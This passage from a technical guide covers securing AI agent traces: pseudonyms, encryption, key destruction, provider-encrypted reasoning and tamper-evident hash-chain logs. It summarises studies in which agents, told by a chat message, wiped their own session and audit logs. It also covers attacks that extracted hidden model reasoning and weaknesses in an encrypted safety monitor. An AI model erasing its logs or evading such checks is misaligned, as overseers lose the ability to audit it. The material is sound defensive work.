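The researchers had chosen the first diagnostic program and the comparison facts with the same families of fault in mind, so the two shared a vocabulary. To check whether the facts were useful more generally, they tried a separately written program on 48 new runs, 42 of them faulty. It reached the correct output in all 42 faulty runs with complete traces and with pseudonyms, in 39 with comparison facts, and in 28 after pattern redaction or field removal. The researchers had decided before the test to accept a loss of at most two correct outputs, so comparison facts, which lost three, narrowly failed.

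In the three lost cases, the program chose no repair. Two involved a wrong delimiter, the character that separates values in a file. The facts included the resulting error but not the delimiter setting, which the program needed to locate the fault.

The other loss came from a misleading fact. The workflow had selected the wrong customer, who had the same number of transactions as the right one but a different total. The facts showed equal counts and unequal sums, so the program looked for a fault in the amounts as well. It found two equally good repairs and chose neither. The pseudonymised trace still had transaction numbers, which showed that these were different transactions. An exporter could have added another fact to show this, but would have had to foresee the problem, which was not necessary with pseudonyms.

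The researchers ran 144 further tests in which a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, carried out the workflows. The original diagnostic program detected all 36 ownership faults when given comparison facts, but none after pattern redaction or field removal. Even after field removal, the model's explanations and tool messages alone exposed the requested customer in 127 runs. When a language model did the diagnosing, it gave 30 correct answers with comparison facts and 26 with metadata, which was no demonstrable advantage.

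All of this evidence comes from synthetic data and faults the researchers inserted. The repairs were changes to a few known settings, which is much easier than finding an unfamiliar fault in a live agent. The results show that software can preserve a comparison while hiding the values, but the perfect repair scores probably won't carry over to other systems.

### Linking traces of the same customer

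The shop has to decide how widely to use each pseudonym key. If it uses a single key for all traces, Ines Vogel gets the same token every time she contacts the agent. An investigator can then find a customer who repeatedly asks for refunds just below the amount that triggers a full recording. But a thief who recognises Ines Vogel in one trace can also find all her other traces.

The shop can instead derive a new key for each trace from the main key:

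trace key = HMAC(key, trace identifier)

token = HMAC(trace key, customer number)

Tokens then match within a trace but not between traces. If the shop needs to follow one customer across several traces, authorised staff can use the main key to recompute her tokens.

Xu and colleagues measured how well an attacker could tell whether two traces had the same customer and input data. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

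| Export | File workflow | Reconciliation | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms, one key for all runs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pseudonyms, new key for each run | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.963 |
| Comparison facts | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.659 |
| Comparison facts with customer tokens, one key for all runs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Using a new key for each run helped a lot in one workflow but very little in another. The exports still contained other material an attacker could match, including hashes of the data, though the researchers did not measure how much these contributed. Matching pairs also shared their input data, so the scores may overstate how easily an attacker could link two unrelated requests from the same person.

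### Identifying customers by row counts

An attacker may not need an identifier. In another test, the attacking program had a record count for each candidate customer and compared these counts with the number of rows the workflow had selected, which the exports included as ordinary metadata. It uniquely identified the requested customer in 97 of 240 runs under each of the 15 policies, including the one that exported only metadata.

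After Xu and colleagues deleted seven fields containing counts of rows, bytes and keys, the attack failed in all 240 runs. The original diagnostic program still produced the correct output for all 210 faults. They did not test the second program on the reduced export or measure whether deleting the fields made traces harder to link.

The amount and date in the refund trace could play the same role. A neighbour who knows that Ines Vogel returned a €79 blanket last week might recognise her trace despite its tokens. The shop could replace the amount with a note that the refund equals the price paid, and the date with a note that the return fell within thirty days. An investigator could still see whether the agent had followed the rules. An attacker who knows something else about a customer may still recognise the trace from another detail. The study did not test attackers who had richer background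 knowledge or used a language model.

### Hiding the company's procedures

Traces can also reveal how a company works. An agent's steps may expose a bank's valuation formula or, in the shop's case, the amount below which nobody checks a refund. A fraudster could exploit that limit, and hiding customers' names doesn't conceal it.

*RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) measured how much other agents could learn from traces of this kind, using 75 long tasks in fields such as chemistry, finance and engineering, and 154 skills to help agents do them. On average, agents passed 68.0% of the checks within each task without the skills and 76.5% with them. Agents that had only seen traces of the skills in use scored between 71.8% and 73.7%, depending on how they reused the traces, so they gained 45% to 67% of the benefit of having the skills.

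RedAct is a method for rewriting such traces before a company releases them. A language model first reads the task and the skill and lists the formulas, thresholds, tool choices and procedures to protect. A person removes duplicates from the list, and a model then rewrites the agent's steps in more general terms. The new version must preserve the order of the steps, the evidence of tool use and the final answer, and the software rejects it if the final answer has changed.

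Agents that learned from the rewritten traces scored 65.5% to 67.5%, slightly worse than agents without any help. The list of protected items made a large difference. When the researchers asked for a general rewrite without the list, one learning method still recovered 52% of the skills' benefit.

About 29% of the protected items remained in the traces, and the rewriting also made the traces harder to audit. The final answers, tool names and other audit fields survived at 91% to 97% of their original level, but two people who read 50 rewritten traces rated the traces 6.5 out of 10 for usefulness in an audit. On the researchers' scale, a 5 or 6 means a reader can roughly follow the agent but cannot locate a specific error, and a 7 or 8 means the main workflow is clear but some details are missing. If the shop rewrote its traces this way, an investigator might learn that the agent had checked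 a refund limit but not which limit it had applied.

RedAct can also add a *watermark*, a harmless extra step that a model trained on the traces tends to copy, so that the owner can later recognise the copying. The most reliable watermarks showed up in 94% to 100% of tests on such models, with false alarms in under 2%. But some watermarks record steps that never happened, such as a check of the agent's computer and its result. That may be acceptable in a trace published as an example, but it would be a false entry in evidence. The shop should make such changes only in copies for outsiders, and keep the original for its own investigators.

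## Encrypting traces and managing the keys

The shop's investigators sometimes need the original trace, with Ines Vogel's name, her message and the model's full reasoning. The shop can encrypt the trace so that nobody can read it without the right key. A thief who can use the key can read it too, so security depends mostly on who can use each key and how much data that key decrypts.

### Disk encryption

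Most cloud storage services encrypt their disks, scrambling data into *ciphertext* when they write it and restoring it when they read it. Someone who steals a drive from the data centre, or buys a discarded drive that the company didn't wipe, gets only ciphertext.

The system also decrypts the data for anyone who logs in and reads it. An engineer who logs in to the trace store sees plain text, and so does a thief with the engineer's password. Disk encryption would not have stopped the person who downloaded Together AI's samples with a leaked credential, or the attacker who ran code on NEAR AI's servers. A company that advertises its logs as "encrypted at rest" may mean only that it uses disk encryption.

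### Data keys and a master key

To keep out a thief who can log in to the database, the shop's software has to encrypt the content before storing it and keep the key somewhere else. The usual design has two kinds of key. When the refund begins, the software creates a random data key for the case. Two operations follow:

ciphertext = Enc(data key, content)

wrapped key = Enc(master key, data key)

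The software stores both results in the trace store and erases the data key from its memory. The master key stays in a *key service*, a separate system that uses the key on request but doesn't hand it out. To read the trace, an investigator's software sends the wrapped key to the service. If the investigator has permission, the service unwraps it and the software can decrypt the content:

data key = Dec(master key, wrapped key)

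content = Dec(data key, ciphertext)

Each case takes a separate request to the key service, which can log it. A thief who wants to read 10,000 traces must make 10,000 requests, and the shop can set a limit or an alert well below that. The shop can also replace its master key with little work, because it only has to rewrap the data keys and can leave the traces as they are. A wrapped key is about 60 bytes, so a million of them take up about 60 megabytes.

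The shop could instead use one data key per customer, which would let it make all of Ines Vogel's traces unreadable at once by destroying her key. But a trace can contain several people's details. In the misdirected refund, the lookup in record 3 returned both Ines and Jonas Vogel. If the software encrypts that record with her key, destroying his key leaves his details there readable. Case keys avoid this if the shop keeps an index of the customers in each case. The index can use pseudonyms. Case keys also let an investigator open the disputed refund without opening everything else Ines has written to the shop. For an agent that handles separate requests, a key per case is probably the better choice.

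### Encrypting individual fields

With *field-level encryption*, the software encrypts each trace's content and leaves the metadata readable, so engineers can still see which tool calls were slow or had failed. They couldn't see this if the software encrypted each trace as a single block. In record 3 of the refund trace, an engineer could read the time, the tool's name, the status code and the tokens customer_4e1 and order_a93. The customer's name, address, telephone number and past orders would be encrypted.

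The encryption should also tie each piece of content to its place in the trace. Modern ciphers can do this by taking the identifiers as an extra input:

ciphertext = Enc(data key, content; trace ID, span ID)

The identifiers remain readable, but decryption fails if they have changed. Moving an encrypted tool result into a different span therefore causes an error instead of creating a believable false record.

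Field-level encryption does not hide the length of the content. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green tested what length can reveal. He put a secret number in a model's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. He then asked it to do a short calculation if a certain binary digit of the number was 0 and a very long one if it was 1. The model's visible answer was the same either way and its reasoning was encrypted, but the length of the ciphertext revealed the digit. He needed repeated trials for each digit and full control over the question, so a thief with a stolen database would learn much less. Still, a customer's message of 2,000 characters is more likely to contain a personal story than one of 80. The software can pad every message to one of a few standard lengths, which takes some extra storage.

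### Logs the agent cannot read back

An intruder who takes over the agent's server gains its permissions. If those include unwrapping data keys through the key service, the intruder can decrypt old traces as well as read new ones.

Public-key encryption separates writing from reading. It uses a pair of keys, a public key that can only encrypt and a private key that decrypts. For each record, the agent's software creates a new data key, encrypts the content with it and wraps it with the public key:

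ciphertext = Enc(data key, content)

wrapped key = Seal(public key, data key)

The private key takes over the role of the master key and stays in the key service, which the agent's server has no permission to use for reading. An investigator's software later recovers the data key:

data key = Open(private key, wrapped key)

Suppose an intruder takes over the server at 15:00. They can watch every refund from then on, but they cannot read the record of Ines Vogel's refund at 14:02 if the software has erased the data keys and the conversation from memory. The record of a refund still in progress is less protected, because the model needs the earlier conversation at every call and the software must keep it available.

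The agent also loses access to its own history, so if it needs to know about a customer's earlier complaints, it has to get them from another system. A developer who installs the wrong public key may not find out until an investigator tries to open a trace months later, so the shop should regularly decrypt a test record. Since anyone with the public key can write a record, successful decryption does not prove that the agent wrote it.

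The table compares what a thief could learn from the refund trace, and from the rest of the store, under each design.

| What the thief has | Disk encryption only | Encrypted fields, master key in a key service | Encrypted fields, public-key logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen disk | Nothing readable | Nothing readable | Nothing readable |
| A copy of the database, made through a login | Everything in the trace, including Ines Vogel's address and eczema | Times, tool names, status codes, pseudonyms and lengths | Times, tool names, status codes, pseudonyms and lengths |
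| An investigator's login | Every trace in the store | Every case the investigator may open | Every case the investigator may open |
| The database and the master or private key | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Control of the agent's server | New refunds, and old traces if the server can read the store | New refunds, and old traces if the server may unwrap keys | New refunds only |

A master key is useless without the database, and a thief is unlikely to obtain the key if the key service never releases it. The more realistic danger is that a thief takes over an administrator's account that is allowed to unwrap every data key, which is as useful as having the master key. The shop should therefore give database administrators no rights over the keys and key administrators no access to the database.

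### Notifying people after a theft

Encryption can also reduce what a company must do after a breach. The GDPR normally requires the company to tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. Article 34(3)(a) removes this duty if the company had applied protection, such as encryption, that makes the data unintelligible to anyone not authorised to read it.

The EDPB (2025) describes a burglary in which somebody steals a USB stick holding a company's encrypted backup of personal data. The company may not have to notify the regulator if the encryption is state of the art, the key is safe, other backups exist and the company can restore the data in good time. This can change if somebody later gets the key.

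If a thief copied only the shop's database, the shop could probably rely on the exemption for Ines Vogel's message and address. It would need the key service's log to support its claim that nobody had unwrapped her data key. The exemption would not cover a theft through an investigator's login, because the software would have decrypted the traces for the thief. It also would not cover the readable metadata, so the shop would still have to tell people if customer tokens, times and amounts could identify them and put them at high risk.

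### Searching encrypted traces

The trace store cannot search text that it cannot decrypt. An engineer can still find every refund that took more than ten seconds, but not every conversation that mentions eczema. This is a bigger problem for security teams, because if an attacker plants a sentence in customers' e-mails, analysts will want to find every other trace that contains it, possibly months after the agent read it.

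The shop can run some searches before encrypting. While the text is still readable, its software could look for known attack phrases and store a flag in the metadata. It could also choose a few words or phrases to index, using the same method as for pseudonyms:

search token = HMAC(search key, phrase)

An authorised analyst searches for a phrase by computing its token and looking for that token in the store. The search finds only exact matches for phrases the shop chose to index. A thief can also see how often each token occurs, and might guess that the most common ones stand for "refund" and "blanket".

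To check for earlier cases of a new kind of attack, somebody has to decrypt the old traces and search them. This seldom takes much computing. If the key service takes ten milliseconds per request, unwrapping the keys for 10,000 refunds takes less than two minutes. But the search program needs permission to open all 10,000 traces, which is the access the case keys were meant to prevent. The analyst can first use metadata to narrow the search, for example to refunds from one week that involved a particular tool. If the shop keeps little metadata, the program will have to open more traces.

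### Customer-managed keys at monitoring services

Some monitoring services let a customer supply the master key. The monitoring service encrypts the shop's traces with data keys, and the shop's own key service wraps and unwraps those keys. The shop can see when the monitoring service asks for a key, and can block further requests by withdrawing permission. Any data keys still in the monitoring service's memory will keep working until it discards them.

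This protects the shop if somebody steals the monitoring service's disks or backups. It also lets the shop make the stored traces unreadable when it ends the contract. But the service still has to decrypt the traces to display them, and it will do so for anyone with a valid session. A thief who exploited the LangSmith flaw that exposed session tokens could have read traces no matter who held the master key.

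For stronger protection, the shop has to encrypt the content before sending it and give the monitoring service no access to the keys. Engineers could still use the service's charts of times and errors, but they could not search conversations there or have a model rate them. The shop would need its own software for reading the text.

### Deleting data by destroying its key

Once nobody can recover a data key, the content encrypted with it is as good as gone. This is key destruction, or crypto-shredding. To delete Ines Vogel's refund, the shop erases its wrapped key, and the ciphertext can stay where it is:

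content = Dec(data key, ciphertext), but the data key no longer exists

The method suits traces well because all copies of a message, including those in backups, become unreadable together if the software encrypted them with the same data key. The shop doesn't have to find the copies or rewrite old backup files.

For this to work, the shop must destroy every copy of the key. If it stores wrapped keys in the trace database and keeps database backups for 90 days, anyone who can restore a backup and use the master key can still read the refund. The shop should keep wrapped keys in a small, separate database whose backups expire sooner. Destroying the master key instead would make every other case unreadable too. Cloud key services also tend to impose a waiting period before deleting a master key, in case somebody ordered the deletion by mistake.

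The data key must also be random. If a developer saves space by computing each key from the master key and the case number, as HMAC(master key, case number), deleting a key achieves nothing because the shop can compute it again.

Destroying the key doesn't affect unencrypted text, such as a developer's saved test or the words in a search index. The readable metadata will also still show that customer_4e1 asked for a refund, unless the shop deletes those fields. Destroying the shop's key also won't stop a thief who has already copied the data key or the decrypted text.

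Such easy deletion also creates a risk for investigators, since one mistaken command can remove the evidence in thousands of cases. The shop should require two people to approve destroying a key, and should block key destruction while a dispute is open. It also has to destroy keys in time to meet its legal deadlines for deletion.

Destroying a key also works only if the cipher stays secure for as long as anyone has the ciphertext. Anthropic and OpenAI's announcement of cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 showed that this is not guaranteed. A thief can store an encrypted log until somebody learns to break the cipher, so the shop should keep as few old traces as it can and re-encrypt the rest if its cipher is in doubt.

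### Encrypted reasoning from model providers

The shop may also be storing ciphertext that it has no key for. Many AI companies hide their models' reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on it. But a model that pauses to call a tool needs its earlier reasoning when it continues, and a provider that has promised not to store anything cannot keep that reasoning. Matthew Green explains that the provider instead encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer, whose software returns it with the next request.

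OpenAI puts the encrypted reasoning in a field called `encrypted_content`, which it includes by default if the customer has turned off storage or has a zero-data-retention agreement. For customers with such an agreement, OpenAI decrypts the field in memory, never writes it to disk and discards it after producing the next response, according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025). Customers can ask for a summary but never receive the original reasoning text.

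Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Claude. Each block of reasoning has a field called `signature`, which despite its name contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer can request a summary written by a different model. On newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the summary is off by default. The blog post *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* describes the result for one Claude Code user, who opened his session logs to inspect the model's reasoning and found a 600-character signature and no text.

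In the refund trace, this affects the records an investigator needs most. An investigator who opens record 4 to learn why the model picked the wrong Vogel may find only ciphertext. The shop therefore has to turn on summaries before anything goes wrong, and even a summary may leave out the decisive detail. In 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning that was about five times as long as the providers' summaries.

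The shop also cannot tell whether the encrypted reasoning mentions Ines Vogel's eczema. Its filters cannot redact the text or replace her name with a pseudonym, and the shop cannot destroy the key because the provider holds it, so it can only delete the whole block.

In May 2026, Matthew Green reported that encrypted reasoning from one OpenAI or Anthropic account also worked in another account at the same company, which suggested that each company used a single key for all its customers. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications, and OpenAI could not reproduce his findings. In August, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) showed that outsiders could use this weakness to recover hidden reasoning from models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

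Researchers collected 6,708 agent sessions that people had published on GitHub and Hugging Face, and recovered 315,320 blocks of reasoning from them. A language model searched the text for private data and found at least one real sensitive item in 328 sessions, or 4.9%. The sessions of real users, as opposed to test runs, contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private cryptographic keys. Of the 704 sensitive items in the reasoning from those sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation.

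Users had probably removed some of the missing items before publishing. Asking the agent to remove sensitive values could make matters worse, because the model often listed them in its hidden reasoning first. The researchers could not compare the recovered text with the originals, but its length closely matched the amount of reasoning the providers had billed for. They expect private logs to contain more secrets than published ones, which seems likely, since people usually publish sessions they consider harmless.

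The attacks stopped working after the researchers reported them. OpenAI now discards encrypted reasoning that arrives from a different organisation or after a switch to another family of models. From GPT-6.2 onwards, it also discards the reasoning if the customer has edited an earlier part of the conversation. Anthropic checks for such edits on its newer models. Encrypted reasoning from four of those models, including Claude Fable 5.2, works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. These checks bind the ciphertext to its context, as the shop's software does when it includes the trace ID and span ID.

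The checks on edits limit when the shop can redact. If its software masks the customer data in record 3 after the model has reasoned about it, the next request may fail, or the model may lose its earlier reasoning. The software should either mask the data before the model sees it or mask only the stored copy and leave the running conversation unchanged.

Panfilov and colleagues advise removing encrypted reasoning from transcripts before sharing them, and treating anything in transcripts already shared as exposed. The shop could go further and drop the blocks from its own traces as soon as a refund is complete. Its investigators can't read the blocks anyway, but without them the agent could no longer resume an old task with its reasoning intact. In a serious case, the shop might keep the blocks for a while, hoping the provider would agree to decrypt them.

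### Hardware enclaves

Traces can stay encrypted in storage, but ordinary software has to decrypt them to search or analyse them. An *enclave* is a protected area of a computer where a program can do this without exposing the text to the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks other programs from reading it.

The shop also needs to know which program is running inside. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it, together with a public key that the enclave has just created:

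statement = Sign(processor's key, hash of program, enclave's public key)

The key service compares the hash with a list of programs the shop has approved. If the hash is on the list, the service encrypts the data keys with the enclave's public key, so only the program inside can use them. The shop could run its search for planted instructions this way. The program would open all 10,000 refund conversations but return only the case numbers of those that contained the phrase, and no analyst would see the others.

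The signed hash proves which program is running, but that program may still have flaws. An attacker who finds one can read any data the program can read. This weakness left NEAR AI's confidential requests open to the intruder. An approved program can also reveal too much in its output, for example by answering unlimited questions about individual customers. The shop also has to trust the maker of the processor. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring their timing or tampering with the hardware.

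### SealCall: checking encrypted actions

*Homomorphic encryption* makes it possible to calculate with data without decrypting it at all. Somebody who has only the ciphertexts of two numbers can produce a ciphertext of their product, which the owner of the key then decrypts:

Dec(Enc(*a*) · Enc(*b*)) ≈ *a* · *b*

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a service that checks an agent's actions before they happen. If the shop hired an outside security company to approve each refund, it would normally have to send that company the customer's message, the proposed tool call and the earlier conversation. The company would then have its own copy of most of the trace. The paper's system, SealCall, lets the company check the refund using ciphertext instead.

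Software under the shop's control first converts the task, the proposed call and the relevant history into a list of numbers, *z*. It encrypts the list and sends it to the security company, which has similar lists, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, for known unsafe calls. The company calculates how closely *z* resembles each of them and returns the encrypted results. The shop's software decrypts them and takes the highest:

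score = max(*z* · *p*₁, ..., *z* · *p*ₖ)

It blocks the call if the score reaches a threshold. The security company never receives the key, so its logs and backups contain only ciphertext, though it can see when requests arrive. The shop's software and the provider of the agent's model still see the plain text. The design also assumes that the security company calculates the score honestly, because it could return a false one.

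The researchers tested SealCall on 1,252 tool calls from public collections of agent runs, 535 of them unsafe. At the threshold that gave the best balance, it scored 0.840 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed unsafe calls and false alarms, and it wrongly blocked 11.2% of the safe calls. With a threshold meant to block no more than 10% of safe calls, it blocked 15.3% of them and caught 82.3% of the unsafe ones. At either false-alarm rate, a shop that handled 1,000 legitimate refunds a day would have to approve more than 100 by hand.

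The encrypted calculation led to the same decision as an unencrypted one in all 760 comparisons, so encryption did not cause the errors. The weakness is SealCall's method of comparing calls with known bad examples. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.913 on the same data and wrongly blocked only 8.9% of safe calls. In a smaller timing test, it was also faster when encrypted, taking 0.043 seconds per check compared with 0.176 for SealCall. With SealCall, however, the shop can look up which known unsafe call triggered the block.

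SealCall's scoring takes about 19 microseconds without encryption and roughly 9,000 times as long with it. Including the time to prepare the text, an encrypted check took 0.66 seconds on average, not counting the time to send about half a megabyte of data over the network. That delay would hardly matter for a refund, but it would matter more for an agent that makes thousands of tool calls.

A more serious problem for the shop is that SealCall gives too little weight to what the user has authorised. Luo and colleagues wrote 80 scenarios in which the proposed call and the history stayed the same while the authorisation changed, for example to allow a different recipient or purpose. Every scenario had a safe and an unsafe version, each worded in two ways. SealCall did not get all four decisions right in any scenario, and neither did the other methods they tried, including logistic regression.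 The misdirected refund is such a case. A refund for order 50977 is correct if Jonas Vogel asked for it and wrong if Ines Vogel did, even though the tool call is the same.

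## Proving a log is intact after content has been deleted

Encryption stops outsiders from reading a trace, but anyone who controls the trace store can still delete or replace records. For example, an employee could get the refund agent to pay a friend and then edit record 5 to hide the payment. An auditor needs a *tamper-evident log*, which makes such changes detectable. But the shop also has to delete Ines Vogel's message about her eczema once the message is no longer needed, and an auditor may not be able to tell an honest deletion from one meant to hide something.

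### Agents that can edit their own logs

An agent may be able to alter its own log. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines agents similar to OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer and can install new skills. Most of these agents keep their log in a simple text file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. Operating systems usually protect their logs better, for example by letting programs add lines to a file but not change existing ones.

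The researchers tested four of these agents, mostly with the recommended default settings. They sent each agent a secret, which was recorded in its session log, and then told the agent in a chat message to delete the log's contents. OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw did so within three attempts, although the developers of IronClaw and NemoClaw had made security a main goal. Only Nanobot's log survived. OpenClaw and NemoClaw also emptied a separate audit log. IronClaw deleted its log entries with all four language models the researchers tried, so a better model is unlikely to fix the problem.

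Pirch and colleagues recommend letting only the agent's core software write to the log and making the storage append-only or tamper-evident. They did not test coding agents or agents that a provider hosts, which usually run under tighter control. The shop's agent could still have the same weakness if its tools can write to where it keeps its traces.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked for public comment on how agents can log their actions and intent "in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". The question appears in a draft from its cybersecurity centre, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Surapani and colleagues describe the question as a call for logs that resist tampering by the agents themselves, but it imposes no requirement. A draft internet standard for agent identity,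 quoted in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), states that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident", but this rule applies only to developers who choose to follow the draft.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A *hash chain* gives each record a hash that also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

For the refund, the software starts from a fixed value h₀, computes h₁ from h₀ and record 1, and continues to h₆. If the employee changes the order number in record 5, the record no longer matches h₅. Replacing h₅ would break the link to h₆, so the employee would have to recompute every later hash in the store. Deleting or swapping records breaks the chain in the same way.

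Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described this kind of log in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Their method protects only what the software wrote before an intruder took over the machine, because the intruder can put anything into later records.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a log for agents on this principle and tampered with a run of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them, but not at the last event, which had no later hash to check it against. The agent log in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) can also lose entries from the end without failing verification, because nothing records how long the chain should be. The shop can close this gap by regularly saving the number of records and the latest hash somewhere the agent cannot write.

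The chain also breaks when the shop deletes something for a good reason. Without Ines Vogel's message, nobody can recompute h₁ from record 1, and verification fails there. The shop could rebuild the chain without the message, but a forger could do the same, so the rebuilt chain wouldn't prove that the log is intact.

### Deleting content without breaking the chain

The shop can avoid this by leaving the content out of the chain and including a *commitment* to it. For each piece of content, the software generates a random value called a *salt* and computes

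cᵢ = H(saltᵢ, contentᵢ)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, metadataᵢ, cᵢ)

The shop keeps the content and the salt in a separate store. While they exist, an auditor can recompute cᵢ from them and confirm that the content is the original. The shop can't substitute a different message, because it would need another salt and text that produce the same hash, and nobody knows how to find such a pair for a modern hash function. After the shop deletes the content and the salt, cᵢ stays in the chain, so every hash in the chain still verifies.

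The table shows what would remain of the misdirected refund.

| Record | Stays in the chain | Deleted with its salt |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Message | Time, length, commitment | Ines Vogel's message |
| 3: Lookup | Time, tool name, status code, order_a93 and order_d15, two commitments | Ines Vogel's record and Jonas Vogel's record |
| 4: Model call | Time, model name, list of messages received, commitment | The model's reasoning |
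| 5: Refund | Time, status code, order_d15, €79 | Nothing |
| Later record: deletion | Date, the items deleted, the rule that required it | Nothing |

An auditor can still verify that the lookup returned two orders and that the agent refunded order_d15. But if Ines Vogel later disputes what she wrote, the auditor can't use the log to resolve the dispute.

Each item needs its own salt, so the shop can delete Jonas Vogel's details and keep hers. The list in record 4 can consist of the commitments to the messages the model received, so an auditor can still check which ones went into the call.

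*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that approves or refuses agents' tool calls, deletes old content in a similar way. It clears the encrypted content of old rows but keeps the rows, whose hashes cover only a digest of the content and the decision. It also adds each deletion to the chain as a new entry, so nobody can use the deletion process to hide evidence without leaving a record.

### Why the commitment needs a salt

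A plain hash of the content would also keep the chain intact, but it could reveal what the shop had deleted. As with pseudonyms made without a key, a thief could recover an order number by hashing every possibility. E-mail addresses are little safer, because criminals already have long lists of them from earlier breaches, and an ordinary graphics card can hash a billion addresses in a second. Longer text is also vulnerable if most of it is predictable. If a thief knows the format of a customer record and every value except a yes-or-no field, they have only two hashes to try.

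A random 16-byte salt has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3 × 10³⁸. After the shop deletes the salt, a thief who guesses the right e-mail address cannot confirm the guess. As with a data key, the shop has to generate the salt at random and delete it from its backups too.

The same problem can undermine key destruction. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event's content but include a hash of the unencrypted content in the chain, and they don't describe using a salt. If the shop copied this design and destroyed the key, somebody could still guess the content and check each guess against the hash. Salting the hash and encrypting the salt together with the content would solve this, because destroying the key would then make both unreadable. Their design also computes each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so the shop would have to destroy or replace the batch key too. They do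 not claim that their erasure method satisfies the GDPR, partly because the remaining metadata may still identify a person.

### Disclosing one record with a Merkle tree

Suppose a bank wants proof that record 5 is genuine. With a hash chain, the bank would need the metadata and commitments of every record between record 5 and a hash it already trusts, including those for other customers' refunds. A *Merkle tree* lets the shop disclose only record 5 and a few hashes.

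The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash, the *root*, is left. Take a batch of eight records, made up of the six from Ines Vogel's refund and two from the next customer's. To prove that record 5 belongs to the batch, the shop gives the bank the record and three hashes: L₆, the hash of record 6; A, the combined hash of records 7 and 8; and B, the combined hash of records 1 to 4. The bank computes

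L₅ = H(metadata₅, c₅)

P = H(L₅, L₆)

Q = H(P, A)

root = H(B, Q)

and compares the result with the root the shop published earlier. If the two match, record 5 was in the batch and nobody has changed it since. The bank learns nothing about the next customer, because the salted commitments make the other hashes impossible to guess.

The proof needs one more hash each time the batch doubles. A shop that handles 1,000 refunds a day produces 6,000 records, and a proof for any of them needs 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach applied such trees to logging in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper used them in *Certificate Transparency* (2013) for public logs of the certificates that identify websites.

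Bindschaedler and colleagues build a tree for every 100 events and hash each root together with the previous one, so a missing batch leaves a gap. In their test, adding the trees exposed the changes to the final event that the chain had missed. An operator can also give an auditor the decryption keys for three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But if a court orders the operator to hand over a batch key, that key decrypts all 100 events in the batch.

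A Merkle proof doesn't stop the shop from choosing which records to show. The shop could disclose record 5, which contains the refund, and withhold the lookup that shows the refund went to the wrong customer. The bank should therefore ask for every record number in the trace, even if some of the content has been deleted.

### Anchoring the log outside the company

Someone with full control of the trace store can write a new history and compute a matching chain and trees. They can also keep two versions and show each to a different auditor. Checking the hashes alone won't expose the fraud, because each version is internally consistent. When Bindschaedler and colleagues forked their log this way ten times, checking the chains and trees detected none of the forks, but comparing the roots with copies stored elsewhere detected all ten.

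*Anchoring* means putting a root or the latest hash where the operator cannot change it. The shop could send a daily root to its accountant, have a timestamping service sign it, or publish it in a transparency log or on a blockchain. Storage that the shop runs itself is weaker. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run by the same organisation may reveal tampering, but that outsiders still have to trust that organisation. The anchor contains no customer data, and deleting a message later does not affect it.

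A blockchain is mainly useful when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues built their system around a blockchain, but they say a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits. They add that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties have agreed on an auditor. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network but $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At the lower price, anchoring the shop's 6,000 daily records would cost about 14 cents a day.

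Until the software anchors a batch, an intruder can rewrite it undetected. At one event per second, a batch of 100 takes 100 seconds to fill. Batches of 10 reduce this to 10 seconds but raise the lower price to about $23 per 100,000 events.

### What tamper evidence costs

Hashing adds little to the time an agent takes. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds per event for their full system, compared with 20 for plain logging. Storage was 512 bytes per event, compared with 272. About one event in a hundred took longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the software had to close a batch and sign its anchor. It could do this in the background. Most of the events were synthetic, but a small test with 38 events from real coding tasks showed a similar pattern.

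*AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its hash-chained recording takes 93 times as long as adding entries to a list in memory. It still handles about 44,600 events per second on one processor core, far more than an agent that waits seconds for each model call could produce. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* needs about 174 microseconds for all its checks on a request with one tool call, mostly to verify signatures that establish who is asking. These figures exclude the work of managing salts and deletions, which is probably the larger burden for a small organization.

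### False and missing records

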